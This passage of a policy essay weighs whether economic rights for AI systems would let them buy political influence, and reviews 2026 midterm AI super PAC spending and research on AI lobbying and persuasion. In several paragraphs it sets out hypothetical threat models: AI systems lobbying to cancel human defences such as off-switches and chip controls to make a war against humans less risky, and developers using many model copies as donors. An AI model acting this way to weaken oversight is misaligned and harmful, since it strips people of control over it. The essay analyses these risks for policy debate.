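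Salib and Goldstein come close to the problem when they write that the parties cannot credibly promise "to not capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts". But their example is a rebellion that leaves no working courts. An AI system that lobbied would leave the courts open and change the rules they apply.

Another of their examples shows that a peaceful outcome can leave open how much each side gets. Humans and AIs are competing for a fixed stock of resources. A war would destroy 20% of it, and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. Humans could get 59% and AIs 41%, or the other way round, and neither side would have a reason to fight. Lobbying could shift the outcome from one division to the other.

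Political influence could also change the range of peaceful divisions of resources. Suppose AI systems persuaded a legislature to cut spending on defences against them, and this raised their chance of winning a war to 75%. The AIs could expect 60% of the resources from fighting, and humans 20%. Peace would then require giving AIs at least 60%, so humans could keep at most 40%.

Salib and Goldstein do consider how economic rights might make violence more dangerous. They conclude that rights would raise the risk only if all of these conditions held:

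1. The AI system has moderate power when it receives the rights.
2. It can use the rights to become meaningfully more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that attacking humans would cost it little and trading with them would bring it nothing.

The proposal targets systems with moderate power, so the first condition would often hold. Political influence is a kind of power, as Salib and Goldstein's phrase "soft power" suggests, so an AI system that could buy it would probably meet the second condition.

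Influence could also help with the third, by making an attack less risky for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans invest in defences, such as an off-switch that works at least some of the time, or a way to cripple production of advanced AI chips if AI systems tried to seize power. Governments would have to pay for these defences and maintain them. An AI system that got them cancelled would face less risk in a war, even if it were no more intelligent than before.

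Political influence would do less to make trade with humans worthless. Salib and Goldstein discuss a possible law that would stop AI systems from improving at valuable tasks that humans still do better. If AI systems got that law repealed, they might come to need human workers less, but they would still have to learn to do the work. Political influence also works through human officials and voters, so an AI system that had cultivated them for 20 years would lose the influence it had built if it attacked.

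For these reasons, political influence alone is unlikely to lead an AI system to attack humans. It might reduce the risk, since a system that gets what it wants from legislatures has little reason to fight. Salib and Goldstein may therefore be right that economic rights make violence less likely, even if people end up living under laws written largely for AI systems.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

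Humans who own AI companies already have political influence, and in 2026 they used it on both sides of the argument about AI regulation. The AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei back Public First, a political funding group that supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a rival network that wanted light federal regulation.

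Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. At least 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided when the article was published.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is not good evidence that its money worked. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending through federal election records. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary of his analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together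 spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

The most expensive race was that of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, although his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. He told Sledge that the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

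Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who designed two other state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a linked group spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

Individuals gave much more than these two networks spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI company, spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. These donors also had interests besides AI, so not all of this money should be counted as spending on AI policy.

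The results fit the wider evidence that money has less effect on elections than donors hope. Democrats campaigned against data centres and the AI industry, and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But unpopularity hurts an industry most in elections. It matters less in lobbying, because few voters will hear about, for example, a clause on data-centre electricity prices that a lobbyist gets added to a long budget bill.

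The AI industry's money was also divided between two networks in 2026, which helped to limit its effect. AI systems that owned property might disagree with one another too, especially if different companies had trained them for different purposes. But they might all agree that the law should protect AI property, just as both networks promoted AI while fighting over how to regulate it.

### Lobbying and persuasion with AI tools

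Researchers were testing AI tools for lobbying several years before these elections. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay had an OpenAI model read summaries of bills in Congress and judge whether each one mattered to a particular company. When it found a relevant bill, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Its judgments were correct about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 71% it would have scored by calling every bill irrelevant. Its improvement over an older OpenAI model, which scored 52%, was more impressive.

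Legislators may not notice whether a person or software wrote a letter. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,000 American state legislators more than 30,000 letters, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Legislators answered the AI-written letters only about two percentage points less often.

Lobbyists routinely use AI tools to track bills, summarise hearings and draft letters. Some also use them to organise what looks like public opinion. In 2025 the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles considered charging fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails against the plan through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign software, and its board rejected the plan. When staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they knew nothing about the emails. Real businesses and residents also opposed the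 plan, so no one can say how much the emails mattered.

AI systems have also become very good at persuading individuals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Additional training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

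A campaign has to get voters to start a conversation with an AI system and stay in it, whereas people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. Once voters are in the conversation, telling them that they are talking to an AI system might not protect them much. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans who read AI-written policy arguments changed their minds just as much when a label said that AI had written them.

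A company or a billionaire can buy the same persuasion today without any AI system owning anything, so a ban on AI property would not stop them.

### What ownership by AI systems would add

When a human owner uses AI for lobbying, the goals are usually the owner's. Even a selfish owner breathes the air, may need a hospital and probably has relatives who will outlive him. Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to let data centres burn more gas in a city with bad air. A human owner who lives there would gain money but lose some of his own health, whereas an AI system that owned the data centres would get the cheap electricity and lose nothing, unless it cared about the people in the city.

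A human owner can also stop funding politics. Brockman could decide next year that it was a waste of money, and an AI company's board could cut its lobbying budget. If an AI system owned the money, only a court or legislature could make that choice for it. Many AI systems would probably prefer to spend their money on something else, but those that did care about politics would be harder to restrain.

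The public would also have fewer ways to hold an AI system accountable for its political influence than a person. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because Brockman and his wife had given money to a super PAC supporting President Trump. Customers could also boycott an AI system that traded with the public, but they could not shame it in its community as they could a person. Harari saw this danger in companies with no human in charge.

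But humans are already less accountable than this comparison suggests. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. An AI system might even be easier to investigate than a human donor if it had to keep the logs that Salib and Goldstein propose.

An AI system with its own money might also do some good in politics. It could pay a lawyer to tell regulators that its developer had hidden a safety problem, or fund a candidate the whole industry opposed. A system that its developer owns has no money for either. Whether many AI systems would act this way depends on their goals, and Salib and Goldstein start by assuming that those goals at least partly conflict with ours.

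### Whether developers would gain the most

AI systems might not use their economic rights independently. Ehrett argues that AI personhood would mainly entrench the political power of the companies that develop AI.

If courts treated what an AI system writes as its company's speech, a developer could withdraw its best models from the public and use them to flood the internet with its own political message, and the First Amendment would protect it. This is a serious worry, but it has little to do with whether AI systems can own property, because companies already have free-speech rights and could try this now.

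In the other scenario, courts recognise AI systems as persons in their own right. The systems would still run on their developers' computers, and Ehrett compares them to fish that can't live outside their aquarium. He expects developers to act as their guardians and speak for them in politics. A company that opposed a safety law could then say it was defending helpless AI systems from the government, which might sound better than defending its profits.

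Supporters of AI property think that a few companies will hold enormous power if they own all the AI systems, and that AI systems that owned themselves would spread that power more widely. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would help free AI systems from their developers, because a system with property and contract rights could rent computers elsewhere and sue a developer that damaged it. But only a few companies control the computing power that the most advanced systems need, so a system that left one of them might have to rent from another.

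A developer could also train a model to share its views on regulation, then let thousands of copies earn and keep their own money. If each copy counted as a separate donor, together they could give a friendly candidate millions of dollars without any instruction from the developer. Because the money would nominally belong to the AI systems, the developer could truthfully say it had given the candidate nothing.
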